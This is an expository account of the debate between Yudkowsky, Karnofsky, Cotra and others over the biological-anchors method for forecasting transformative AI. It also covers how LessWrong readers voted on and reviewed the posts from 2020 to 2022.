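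Other readers argued in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* about whether forecasters should focus mainly on computing power. Carl Shulman noted that the computing power used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour devoted to it had grown by only a few. He concluded that hardware probably explained more of the progress and deserved most of a forecaster's attention. Vanessa Kosoy objected that even a constant number of researchers keeps producing better algorithms, so slow growth in labour does not mean that knowledge has stopped improving. She asked whether older search methods could match AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, with any reasonable amount of extra computing power.

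Paul Christiano's chess figures give some support to both sides. A modern chess program could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. By this measure, hardware had contributed more than software. But software matters far more for matching the programs of 2015, because the old programs gain so little from extra computation that they basically cannot reach that level. The trade-off between hardware and knowledge therefore depends on how good the program has to be. This fits Yudkowsky's argument, since nobody had measured the trade-off for AGI.

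### The brain's 20 watts

Yudkowsky argued that brains and chips use computation as differently as they use energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. He thought people found the comparison of computation more plausible only because they knew less about the details. In his view, anyone who learned how a brain computes, and how the first AGI would compute, would see that the two had little in common, so people should discount the comparison even before learning those details.

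He also argued that a skilled builder could make a mind at least as powerful as a human one with less computation than a brain uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once. A chip can do billions of steps in sequence, and a sequential machine can imitate a parallel one without extra operations, but the reverse is not always true. Synapses are also noisier than transistors, and evolution has had little time to refine general intelligence. To show how wasteful biology can be, he estimated that the brain is about half a million times less energy-efficient at computing than the laws of physics allow.

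One commenter disputed this last claim, pointing out that cells copy DNA using close to the minimum possible energy. Another replied that energy efficiency was irrelevant because the question was how much computation a mind needs. Even if Yudkowsky was right about all of this, his argument shows only that a brain uses more computation than the minimum a mind needs. Engineers might still need about as much computation as a brain uses, or much more, when they first succeed.

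In his reply, Karnofsky described a world in which he would take a forecast based on power seriously. Researchers there could separate power used for computing from wasted power. AI would improve steadily as it used more of this useful power, and it would have reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's consumption. It would now be coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's consumption and starting to succeed at vision and speech recognition. There would also be no obviously better measure than power. In reality, computation is a better measure, because the main reason to expect more power to help is that it allows more computation. Karnofsky also thought scientists were more likely to match the brain's computational efficiency than its energy efficiency.

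Yudkowsky and Karnofsky drew different conclusions from simple animals. In a conversation Yudkowsky imagines taking place in 1988, Eliezer tells Moravec that if biological computing power were a good guide, the supercomputers of the day should already be better at matching spiders' agility and eyesight. Karnofsky thought in 2021 that AI had begun to show insect-like abilities at around the expected scale. He gave no measurements, so this is an impression rather than a test. But a rough match between computation and ability in several animals would be evidence for comparing AI with animals by computation, and nobody has a similar match for power consumption.

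Yudkowsky made the same objection to estimates based on evolution. He argued that people who invent programs and train them use computation so differently from natural selection that the total amount evolution used is irrelevant. Karnofsky found this hard to understand. He replied that people can surely use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, so an amount that was enough for evolution should be enough for them. He thought it was reasonable to reject that amount as a median, but not to call it irrelevant.

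Adam Shimi, who wrote several long comments defending what he took to be Yudkowsky's meaning, replied that evolution and human researchers search for minds in different ways, so anyone who uses one to predict the other must show that they are connected. He accepted that re-running evolution in enough detail would set an upper limit on the computation needed, but thought the limit was too high to help forecast a date. Karnofsky answered that even the evolution anchor implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. Under Cotra's assumptions, a developer could afford the anchor's median computation requirement in the late 2070s. The limit therefore restricts the date, as long as hardware keeps getting cheaper for another half-century and Cotra was right to leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings.

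### The earlier forecasts

Yudkowsky thought he had seen this kind of forecast fail before. He presented Cotra's report as the latest in a series:

| Forecaster | Biological quantity | Estimate | Conclusion, as Yudkowsky gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Computation a brain performs | 10^13 operations per second | AGI in about 2010 |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2001 | Computation a brain performs | 2 × 10^16 operations per second | A $1,000 computer matches the brain in 2023 |
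| An internet user, about 2006 | Computation in the evolution of the brain | About 10^43 operations | AGI is not coming soon |
| Ajeya Cotra, 2020 | Six anchors | 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP | Median of about 2050 |

Moravec estimated how much computation the retina performs, since scientists understand it better than any other part of the brain, and scaled the result up to the whole brain. He then extended a graph of computing power and predicted that supercomputers would reach this level by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, but AGI did not follow. The internet user tried to correct Moravec by counting the computation it took to create human intelligence instead of the amount needed to run it. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had done much the same by switching to the parameters and training runs of neural networks. He argued that if it is a mistake to compare AI with biology at all, choosing another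 biological quantity will not correct it.

Yudkowsky was harder on this kind of reasoning than on the people who used it, and he counted himself among them. In 1999, as a teenager, he had called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human control or understanding, and he once wore a T-shirt with the words "Singularity 2005". He mentioned this somewhat reluctantly, after Luke Muehlhauser read a draft and suggested that he acknowledge it.

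Yudkowsky also cited a rule he attributed to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put human-level AI about 30 years away. The novelist Vernor Vinge referred to the rule in a 1993 speech at NASA, while predicting superhuman intelligence within 30 years. Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050, also 30 years away. Yudkowsky suspected that 30 years sounds reasonable to people, and that inputs nobody could measure well, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, had allowed the model to produce that figure.

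Karnofsky thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated how well Platt's rule fits past AI forecasts. Matthew Barnett had plotted the rule against those forecasts and considered the match fairly good for a half-joking law. Karnofsky expected a proper trend line to put AGI more than 30 years away. A commenter then fitted one and agreed. When he left out forecasts of dates after 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the line came closer to Platt's rule, and the median forecast put AGI 25 years away.

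Karnofsky added that the report did not automatically lead readers to 30 years. His own median was 40 years away, while several people he knew had read the same analysis and arrived at 15 years or less. This range of estimates is a good answer to the charge that the method always produces the same date, but it partly supports Yudkowsky's other suspicion, that people can adjust the inputs until they reach a date they find believable.

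Yudkowsky also raised a possible defence that deserved more attention than he gave it. The OpenPhil character says that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have given a date of around 2050. Under Platt's rule, the date should instead get a year later every year. Eliezer replies only that people keep trying this and that it never works.

Karnofsky also did not accept that the older forecasts had been bad. He took Yudkowsky to expect AGI between about 2025 and 2040. If that was right, a 1988 prediction of 2010 to 2020 was extremely good for a forecast of an unfamiliar technology decades ahead, made when most people would have said AGI was not close. Karnofsky also argued that "a few decades" had been a sensible answer for the past few decades, given his own timeline and even more so given Yudkowsky's.

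Moravec may not have made the prediction for which Yudkowsky criticised him. Christiano quoted Moravec's prediction in his book *Mind Children* that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would be by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast of major effects somewhere between those dates. Another commenter found a passage in the book that puts human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028. When someone cited a later paper, Yudkowsky had replied that Moravec could have changed his mind between 1988 and 1998 as his first prediction came to look less likely.

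Moravec's account suggests that he changed his estimate of the computing power required more than he changed the date. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he explained that for his next book he had scaled up from the retina by volume rather than neuron count, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger. This raised the requirement tenfold, to 10^14 operations per second. Computing costs had been falling faster than before, so he still expected a $1,000 machine to meet the requirement by about 2030.

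The record therefore contains few clear failures. Moravec's forecast for supercomputers was nearly right, and neither his date for cheap machines nor Kurzweil's date of 2023 had arrived by 2021. Yudkowsky instead criticized Kurzweil for expecting computers to keep improving at the usual pace for decades after machines had matched people, even though those machines could speed up the research. The internet user had said only that AGI was not coming soon, and 15 years later it had not come.

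Christiano objected more broadly that a critic has to compare a method with others to show that it has failed, and he thought forecasts resembling biological anchors had done relatively well. Oliver Habryka replied that people can often tell that a method is bad before they can describe a better one. Christiano agreed, but thought "never works" was an overstatement without some evidence about how such forecasts had compared with others. Shimi wrote that Yudkowsky could have left out Platt's rule without losing any of his real arguments. That seems right, since the argument from three unknowns would apply equally well to the first such forecast anyone made.

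### New methods before brute force

Yudkowsky also argued that if the estimate showed anything, its date was too late. Cotra had estimated the cost of a training run in which developers use gradient descent, the standard training procedure, to update a network of about 3 × 10^14 parameters some 10^13 times. Yudkowsky did not believe anyone would do it that way. He argued that AI researchers look for the cheapest way to reach the next milestone, and that within 20 or 30 years they would find something better than a very large version of the methods of 2020.

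An estimate based on a known way of building a mind tends to be too high, even if nobody knows what method will replace it. Knowledge usually grows, so the least computation with which people know how to build a mind tends to fall. Yudkowsky said that in 2006 he had found the estimate of 10^43 operations absurdly high, though he had no idea that gradient descent would take over from other methods. The estimate was for a procedure whose main attraction was that people could use it without understanding minds at all.

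Yudkowsky gave an example of how quickly the field could change. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to predict its customers' ratings. The submission that won in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models. Later researchers would have trained one large network instead, but at the time nobody had a standard way to turn much more computation into much better results. Yudkowsky suggested that another such change might already be under way. His illustration was mixture-of-experts, a technique for training smaller networks separately and combining them, although he did not expect this one to succeed.

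For readers who insisted on using biology, Yudkowsky suggested a scale running from the computation needed to repeat evolution down to the computation needed to run one brain. He said gradient descent had already moved the requirement about ten orders of magnitude towards the brain, and later discoveries would move it further. He admitted that this was a clever argument for people determined to make a mistake. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who commented at length, replied that Cotra was already doing this, with a lifetime anchor at one end, an evolution anchor at the other, and an assumption about how fast the requirement falls. But he expected it to fall faster than she assumed. A halving every two and a half years seemed about right to him for ordinary progress, but left out the important ideas that appear about once a decade.

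Yudkowsky did not think any halving time could represent such ideas, and he tested the assumption against past progress. If the requirement halves every two to three years, algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. The methods of 2006 should then match any result of 2021 with about 50 times the computation, and a professional-level Go program built with them would need only 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo. He found this implausible because the methods of 2006 could not make good use of so much computation.

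Cotra answered in the comments that she meant the computation a strong team, about the size of AlphaGo's, would have to buy if it had an almost unlimited budget and two to five years to work. The team could invent new methods along the way, so the requirement did not assume methods frozen in a given year. On that definition, she thought researchers could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more computation, though she was not sure how much more. Her answer removes the absurd result, but it also makes the halving time harder to check, since nobody gave a team that kind of budget in 2006.

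Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption the report does not make. He quoted a passage in which Cotra considers what would happen if transformative AI came from a completely different approach. She wrote that if the brute-force route would work, her probabilities were likely to be too low, because somebody might find a cheaper route first. Some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that the probabilities were too low. She weighed this against reasons to expect delay and decided to treat the results as a "rough central estimate".

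He also doubted that a new approach was likely to take over as soon as Yudkowsky expected. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly ten years, and researchers had taken neural networks seriously for much of the field's history. Approaches may have changed more often before 2012 because none worked very well. Karnofsky thought it was unreasonable to be confident that a new one would dominate by 2040, even if AGI arrived by then.

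A commenter answered that the real possibility was new designs and training methods that made neural networks much more efficient, not something that replaced them. Another replied that Cotra already counted such improvements as algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a better form of mixture-of-experts would still be deep learning, but argued that even such a small change would invalidate the calculation if it reduced the compute required faster than Cotra assumed. Much of this disagreement is therefore about how fast the compute requirement would fall, the input Cotra had researched least.

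### How much a bound can answer

It is easier to see what Karnofsky's reply achieves with some simple arithmetic. Let q be the probability that developers can afford the brute-force route by a certain year, and p the probability that the route works if they can afford it. Let r be the probability that some other route has succeeded by then if brute force has not. Assuming that developers use a working route as soon as they can pay for it,

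probability of arrival = pq + (1 − pq) × r

Suppose q is 50%, roughly Cotra's figure for 2050, and p is 80%. Brute force alone then gives a 40% chance of arrival by that year. If r is 25%, the total rises to 55%. If p is 20% and r is still 25%, brute force gives 10% and the total is about 33%, most of which comes from the other routes.

New methods raise r, so they can only make arrival by a given year more likely. The argument that researchers will find methods that need less compute is therefore a reason to call the estimate an upper bound, not an objection to it, and Cotra gave that argument herself.

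The argument from three unknowns is harder to answer. A bound removes the need to predict how knowledge will grow, because the forecaster has to estimate the cost of only one route. But the forecaster still has to know that this route would work for about the stated price, so the unknown link between knowledge and computation becomes uncertainty about p. Someone who puts p at 80% learns a lot from the price of computation, while someone who puts it at 20% learns little. Yudkowsky thought the route was more likely to fail than to work, so the bound answers his argument only if he is wrong about that.

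A commenter named greghb raised a further doubt about p under *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Language models can learn from the vast amount of text people have already written, but nobody knew what data would teach a model to do the work of a scientist, or how to tell whether the existing data was enough. Another reader thought companies could pay for what they needed, since a firm that spends $10 billion on computation could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years to build training environments. Greghb replied that people find such projects easy to imagine because they think of the easy cases, such as translating texts or labelling videos.

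Karnofsky later agreed with greghb on most of these points. He called the shortage of data and environments one of the most compelling objections to the report, stronger than those Yudkowsky had focused on. He kept his timeline because several decades is a long time and he expected developers to work hard on data once they had plenty of computing power. That expectation may well be right, but it is a judgement about researchers' ingenuity rather than a result of the report's calculation.

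Calling 2050 an upper bound is also difficult to justify because it comes from Cotra's best guesses. Her conservative median of 2090 would be a safer limit. Her aggressive inputs gave 2040, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. The 2050 date is an upper limit only in the sense that it ignores routes that need less compute than brute force, and it may still be too early if her guesses about the brute-force route are wrong.

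Karnofsky did not always treat the report as a bound. In a summary written before the dispute, he had called it the best available method for making a "best guess estimate" of when transformative AI would arrive. His own median was about 2060, later than Cotra's. He wrote in the bounding post that he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most subjects he would call that a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought that people who make such a dramatic prediction have a burden of proof. Cotra also turned a structural bound into a central estimate, by judging that the delays she had left out roughly cancelled the shortcuts. Yudkowsky's argument about new methods does apply to that judgement, because he thought the shortcuts mattered more.

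Karnofsky had a stronger case when he argued that transformative AI had at least a certain chance of arriving by a given date. He put the chance at 10% or more by 2036 and at about two-thirds by 2100. A bound cannot support the claim that AI is unlikely to arrive early, yet he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%. He had to defend that position by citing the burden of proof and the number of uncertain steps in every argument for an early date.

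### Whether doubt should move the date

Humbali argues that because Eliezer expects AGI earlier than Open Philanthropy does, he puts more probability on each of the next few years, so his distribution is less spread out (it has lower entropy). If Eliezer admits that he may be wrong, Humbali says, he should spread it out more, which will push his median later, towards 2050. Yudkowsky said he had met this argument in real life, from somebody who seemed offended that he had not moved his opinion at all towards Open Philanthropy's.

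Yudkowsky answered with the extreme case of a forecaster whose median is 50,000 years from now. This forecaster has an extraordinarily spread-out distribution but is also about 99% sure that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali has to admit sounds overconfident, so a wider distribution is not always a humbler one. Yudkowsky argued that Humbali was assuming that a median 30 years away is the neutral position, to which everyone should return when in doubt. He considered that median another guess, based on reasoning he had already rejected.

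Several commenters tried to identify Humbali's exact mistake. One pointed out that a forecaster can move some probability from the peak around 2050 to the years just ahead, where Cotra's model gives very little, making the distribution more spread out and its median earlier. Others argued that a probability distribution already includes the forecaster's doubts, so a reminder that they could be mistaken is no reason to change it. If they find a particular error in their reasoning, they should return to what they believed before they made it, and there is no general reason for that to be a later date.

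Yudkowsky made clear that Open Philanthropy did not argue like Humbali, and Karnofsky did not defend Humbali's argument. Karnofsky wrote that if people expected AI soon for reasons unrelated to biological anchors, the report gave them no positive reason to change their minds. He considered it more useful to people who started out thinking AI was far off and could safely be ignored. He thought it could also correct people who expected AI soon from a simple comparison with the brain, and said Cotra's work had lengthened his own timelines for this reason. He had no alternative method good enough to justify ignoring the report, but did not think it unreasonable that someone else might.

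Karnofsky and Yudkowsky still disagreed on one point, the burden of proof. Karnofsky thought that anyone who predicted an early date had to meet it, while Yudkowsky saw no reason why it should favour a later date. A commenter suggested separating the question of when AI will arrive from what to do about it. Even if people who predict an early date bear the burden of proof on timing, their opponents may bear it on preparation, since people usually lose less by preparing too soon than too late.

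### An uninformative method and a late date

Near the end of the debate, the OpenPhil character points out that Eliezer has to choose between two criticisms. If the brute-force route would work with about the amount of computation Cotra estimated, 2050 is a soft upper bound, and Eliezer can reasonably say that AGI will probably come sooner. If the route might need much more than that, 2050 is not an upper bound, but Eliezer loses his reason for calling it too late.

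Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice" in this and revised his claim. He now said that the biological estimate, on its own terms, would be very little help in predicting when AGI will arrive and, separately, that Open Philanthropy's timelines happened to be too long according to his own model.

Kokotajlo wrote that the OpenPhil character was completely right. He thought the long-horizon anchor, and even the medium-horizon one, was a soft upper bound, and that the forecast was therefore too late. Shimi replied that Kokotajlo had overlooked the revision, in which Yudkowsky rejects the method and then separately compares its answer with his own. Kokotajlo accepted this reading and said that in that case he disagreed with Yudkowsky. He agreed that the date was too late, but considered Cotra's framework the best one he knew for estimating a probability distribution, which people need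 to decide whether to go to graduate school or which research project to start. He replaced her six anchors with his own distribution for the amount of computation required and kept the rest of the model. Shimi answered that this still required evidence about how much computation AGI would take, and that Yudkowsky's whole argument was that nobody had any.

Yudkowsky gave up a small but important part of his argument. Earlier in the dialogue he had said that the estimate was predictably too high, because researchers would find methods that needed less compute. That conclusion follows only if brute force would have worked with roughly the stated amount of compute, and he thought it probably would not. After the revision, his claim that the date was too late depended on a model of his own that he did not set out. He declined to give a median, since he considered it harmful to name particular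 years, and said only that his behaviour seemed to imply one well before 2050. Alexander notes in *Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had also offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Readers could therefore examine why he called the method uninformative, but they had very little evidence for checking his claim about the date.

The two claims also need different evidence. If AGI arrives in 2030, a median of 2050 was too late, but the method could still be sound and have failed because of a single bad input, such as the rate of algorithmic progress. The method could also be worthless even if AGI arrives in 2050, since a forecaster who spreads probability widely enough will sometimes be right by luck. To show that the method was uninformative, a critic would have to show that it gives no useful date even with accurate figures for spending, hardware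 and algorithms, or that the computation used by successful AI systems is unrelated to the biological estimates. By 2026, Alexander had concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible, although most of the report's disputed assumptions had held up. That is good evidence that the date was too late, and some evidence against the claim that the method was uninformative.

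## How readers voted and reviewed, 2020 to 2022

LessWrong users gave Cotra's report a higher score than either Yudkowsky's critique or Karnofsky's reply, but they wrote far more comments under the critique.

| Post | Date posted | Karma | Comments | Date of these figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report | 18 September 2020 | 215 | 56 | 3 June 2025 |
| The critique | 1 December 2021 | 158 | 142 | Undated, probably 2025 |
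| The reply | 23 December 2021 | 149 | 46 | Undated, probably 2025 |

The figures for the report come from Cotra's LessWrong profile, and the others come from an undated list of 2021 LessWrong posts. The reply has 149 points in that list, as it did in March 2025, so the list probably dates from about then.

### What the karma is worth

The report leads the critique by 57 points. About 29 ordinary upvotes from users with 1,000 karma would close that gap, or fewer if some were strong votes, so it is too small to show which post readers found more convincing.

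On the Alignment Forum, where only members' votes count, the report had 75 points and 44 comments in October 2025, according to Cotra's profile there. The report again had a modest lead over the reply, which had 59 points at an unknown date.

The reply's score hardly changed between 2024 and 2026. Under *Draft report on AI timelines*, LessWrong lists the posts that link to the report, along with their scores. The reply had 150 points on 4 May 2024, 149 on 25 March 2025 and 155 on 20 August 2026. Readers do still vote on old posts, as a July 2023 post about when AGI will arrive rose from 95 points to 140 over the same period. The reply's score could therefore have changed a lot as people learned more about the pace of AI. These figures begin more than two years after the dispute, so they don't show how the votes came in at the time.

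The report's score was unremarkable even among Cotra's own posts. In June 2025, her 2022 update on her timelines had 293 points, and another of her posts from summer 2022, on how transformative AI might lead to an AI takeover, had 368. The report stands out more for how often people linked to it. By August 2026, more than 150 posts and comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum had done so, including newsletters, literature reviews, rival forecasting models and career advice. People also link to work they reject, but this many links over six years means the report had become a standard reference in arguments about timelines.

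The critique also drew 142 comments, which Karnofsky recommended to his own readers. The comments are evidence that people were interested in the critique, though not necessarily that it persuaded them.

### First place in the 2020 Annual Review

LessWrong published the results of its Annual Review of 2020 posts on 2 February 2022. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, 211 voters cast 2,877 votes on the 121 posts in the final round. That is about 14 votes per voter, so the average voter did not vote on almost nine out of ten posts.

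The winner depended on whose votes the organisers counted:

| Votes counted | First place | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Users with at least 1,000 karma | The report | Narrow, in a leading group of four |
| Alignment Forum members | The report | Very large |
| All users | microCOVID | A landslide |
| All users, with high-karma votes counted three times | microCOVID | Very large, with the report second |

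microCOVID.org was a website where people could estimate their risk of catching Covid from everyday activities. Its announcement on LessWrong was one of the 2020 posts.

Users with at least 1,000 karma slightly preferred the report to the other leading posts, while everyone else strongly preferred microCOVID. The weighted total in the last row is three times the score from the high-karma users plus the score from everyone else. MicroCOVID had the higher total despite scoring lower than the report with that first group, so its lead among everyone else must have been more than three times as large as the report's lead among high-karma users.

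One commenter had expected something like this, because high-karma users tend to care more about technical posts on AI alignment. The disagreement was almost entirely about first place. The rankings for all users and for high-karma users had the same top ten posts, except for the one in tenth place. Newer users therefore also placed the report near the top, but well behind a post they could use during the pandemic.

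The result among Alignment Forum members is the most informative, since they knew the subject best, but also the least surprising. Many of them worked in a field that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, and a long, quantitative report on when their problem would become urgent was useful to them.

Voters could have read Yudkowsky's critique before the final vote. He posted it on 1 December 2021, at about the time the two-month Review began, and Karnofsky replied on 23 December. Users could apparently still submit reviews on 13 January, so both posts had been public for about three weeks or more when the final vote opened. Nobody recorded how many voters had read the critique, which has an estimated reading time of 65 minutes on LessWrong. But the forum's most engaged users were the most likely to have read it, and they still ranked the report first.

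The critique may even have helped the report, since voters judging a post's significance could reasonably take a very long attack by the site's founder as a good sign. The organiser who announced the prizes on 20 February noted how much discussion the report had inspired. He planned to include both the critique and the reply as "contextual reviews" in LessWrong's collection of the best posts of 2020, which they could not have entered on their own because they were written in 2021. New readers would then find the report together with the main argument against it and the main defence.

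microCOVID's success is another reason not to treat the result as a verdict on whether the forecast was right. Several users asked whether the Review was meant to reward a tool that was plainly useful but might not count as intellectual progress. The organiser answered that he had learned from it to divide a risk into small units that can be added together, and that he expected the idea to be useful elsewhere. In the same way, a reader might have voted for the report's method and thrown out its date.

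### The review that supported the report

The report received one formal review, which Kokotajlo wrote under *Draft report on AI timelines*. He called the report "the best thing that's ever been written about AI timelines" but disagreed with its forecast.

Kokotajlo said that when people who had not read the report asked about his timelines, he explained its framework and told them that every discussion of timelines should begin there. When people who had read it asked, he explained what he would change. He thought the distribution of required computation should be substantially lower, and he worried that the requirement would fall faster than Cotra projected, either of which would make the forecast date earlier.

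Kokotajlo also proposed forecasting the "AI point of no return" instead of transformative AI. He meant the time when people lose most of their ability to influence how things turn out, which could come before any large change in economic growth. Someone who cares about the point of no return could therefore accept every number in Cotra's model and still conclude that people have less time to prepare than her date implies. In another post from 2020, Kokotajlo had argued against using GDP to measure timelines, and one LessWrong user donated money to thank him for changing their mind.

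Kokotajlo explained his praise by comparing the report to the models that climate scientists use. He thought this kind of forecast was better than extending a graph of past AI performance, listing factors that might speed up or slow down progress, or polling people with loosely relevant credentials. Karnofsky had made the same comparison, but to argue that Cotra's model left out too much to serve as more than a bound. Kokotajlo knew about the omissions but thought users could fill them in.

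His example was the common objection that AI developers would run short of training data before they ran short of computation. Kokotajlo replied that the framework does not assume otherwise. Someone who holds this view can put much of the probability on very large computation requirements, to represent how hard the task would be with the data available in 2020. They can then replace Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress with the rate at which they expect data collection to improve. He admitted that this makes the model harder to use and its results more boring.

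This is a fair defence of the structure, but it is also why the review cannot settle the dispute with Yudkowsky. Readers learn very little from a model that accepts almost any input until somebody supplies the inputs, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could do that reliably.

Kokotajlo also warned against treating the report as one forecast among many, for example by averaging the date from Cotra's model with one from a trend in world output. He thought people should start from Cotra's model and adjust it for whatever it leaves out. His reason was presumably that other trends are evidence about the model's inputs or omissions, so averaging the dates hides why they differ. His advice is sound only if the model's basic structure is right. If Yudkowsky was correct that the link between computation and intelligence was unknown, a second method that did not depend on this link would be a useful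 check.

### The critique comes 94th

The critique did much less well a year later, in the Review of posts from 2021. LessWrong users nominated 452 posts, 149 of which received at least one review, and 238 people voted. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* ranks the critique 94th. Karnofsky's reply is not in the ranking because nobody had reviewed it, so it could not enter the final vote.

*Prizes for the 2021 Review* describes two posts scoring well ahead of the rest, then a group of six or seven, then a smooth tail with no clear cutoff. The critique, ranked in the nineties, was in that tail, where a few more votes could have moved it several places up or down. It had done better than about 300 nominated posts that received no review, but it was far from the top, where the report had finished a year earlier.

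The critique's result could not have been predicted from its 158 karma points, which put it close to many posts that did much better or slightly worse. A guide to signing up for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, had 150 points in the same undated list and came 14th. One of Karnofsky's posts on humanity's future had 147 and came 17th. A post by Christiano about secure homes for digital people had 161 and came 112th. Readers evidently used their Review votes differently from their everyday upvotes, as the organisers had asked them to.

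Dislike of Yudkowsky does not explain the critique's low rank, because his essay on naming a price at which one would gladly do a favour came third, and a transcript of his discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo about the difficulty of alignment came tenth. The format does not explain it on its own either. The organiser who awarded the prizes found the discussion with Ngo fairly hard to read and short of easily digestible conclusions, but it still finished 84 places above the critique.

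In a review quoted in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, suggested that some of Yudkowsky's arguments had trouble getting a hearing because many people's jobs and funding depend on those arguments being false. He meant the arguments that alignment is extremely hard, which threaten much more of the field's work than an argument about forecasting method does. Yet voters gave tenth place to Yudkowsky's discussion with Ngo, in which Yudkowsky made those arguments. If this kind of pressure had lowered the critique's rank, it should have lowered the discussion's rank more.

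The vote took place in the winter of 2022–23, after Cotra had moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and shortly after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Both events made it easier to believe Yudkowsky's claim that the report's date was too late. His critique still placed low, which suggests that most voters were not ranking posts by how well their predictions were doing. They may have wanted an idea they could build on, and Yudkowsky had told them to stop using a method without offering another way to estimate a date.

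### A higher place for working inside the framework

Voters were much more enthusiastic about Kokotajlo's "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute," which came eighth. He asked nearly the same question as the critique but kept Cotra's framework. Readers were to imagine that people in 2020 suddenly had a trillion times as much computing power (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs) and estimate the probability that this would be enough for transformative AI.

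OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A trillion times as much is 3 × 10^35, roughly ten times Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor. Kokotajlo was therefore asking about the assumption that divided Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, whether something close to existing methods would work if run at enormous scale. He called this the big crux, the main source of disagreement about timelines.

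Under *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, Kokotajlo explained why the answer has such a large effect on the date. Suppose a forecaster raises the probability that 12 orders of magnitude more computation would be enough from 50% to 80%. The extra 30 percentage points must be distributed among those 12 orders, and it would be strange to put them all near the top. If the forecaster spreads them evenly, 15 points go to the first six orders, which end at about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Under Cotra's assumptions about budgets and hardware, developers could afford that much in about 2035, even without better algorithms. So a forecaster who becomes more confident that an enormous amount of computation would be enough should also consider AI in the next 15 years considerably more likely.

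Kokotajlo sketched five things people might build with so much computing power. For one, they would train a much larger version of GPT-3, then use a process modelled on evolution to search for good ways to combine many calls to it. For another, they would run vast numbers of detailed engineering simulations.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist praised Kokotajlo's question but criticized his sketches. Forecasters usually imagine an AI system and ask how much computation it would take. They rarely ask what else someone could do with the same amount, so they may miss an easier way to get the same result. Nostalgebraist said that asking this second question had influenced their own view of Cotra's report. But they complained that Kokotajlo described how much computation went in and left readers to assume that something impressive would come out. His evolutionary search would use a population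 of about 50,000 for about 50,000 steps. GPT-3's computing budget would be enough for a smaller version, with a population of about 1,600 for about 1,600 steps, and nobody could say what either version would achieve.

This is close to Yudkowsky's objection that nobody knew how computation turns into intelligence. Kokotajlo agreed that his examples needed much more support. He still thought the probability was high, but the post's main contribution was to show people what they should be arguing about.

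Other reviewers, including Adam Shimi, thought the post's relevance depended on whether anyone could obtain 12 more orders of magnitude of compute soon. Kokotajlo answered that the amount was purely hypothetical and that he had said so. He was dismayed that several careful readers had missed his main point, and he thought nostalgebraist had also misunderstood the purpose of Cotra's report. The organiser agreed that Shimi's group had described the post unfairly in that respect, but considered both reviews useful.

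Kokotajlo's post ranked 86 places above the critique. He gave readers a probability to estimate and a way to see how their estimate would change the date. LessWrong's voters may have found this more useful than an argument for giving up the forecast, and it was also much easier to discuss piece by piece.

### Alexander's essay and the question of whom to trust

In February 2022, three weeks after the results for 2020 came out, Scott Alexander introduced the dispute to the readers of his blog, many of whom did not follow the AI safety forums. Yudkowsky had called biological forecasting "The Trick That Never Works". Alexander took neither side in the title of his post, "Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work".

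Alexander posted a copy on LessWrong in August 2023, and it had 91 points three years later. The posts it discussed scored much higher, but many LessWrong users had probably read the original 18 months earlier. He returned to the subject in 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, when he could compare the forecast with events.

A survey in October 2022 gives a more direct idea of whose judgement people relied on. The organisers advertised it on the EA Forum and LessWrong and asked users whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Ninety-one users responded.

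Respondents most often named Cotra or themselves, meaning that they relied on their own view. Each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone lower down. The organisers also tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

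Respondents named Cotra at least twice as often as Yudkowsky, ten months after he called Cotra's method worthless. The report's influence was probably wider than this comparison suggests, because Karnofsky and Kokotajlo both relied on it for their own timelines. The organisers recognised that some of these opinions were related, and in one analysis they grouped Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the report together, grouped Yudkowsky and MIRI together, and left Kokotajlo on his own.

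The sample is a serious weakness because anyone who saw the advertisement could take part. The organisers warned that the respondents probably did not represent forum users in general, let alone everyone who made decisions based on timelines. They had not asked how much weight people gave to each choice. There is also no clear line between deferring to someone and agreeing with them after checking a few of their arguments. One commenter suspected that some respondents claimed to rely on their own judgement because it sounded better, even though the survey was anonymous.

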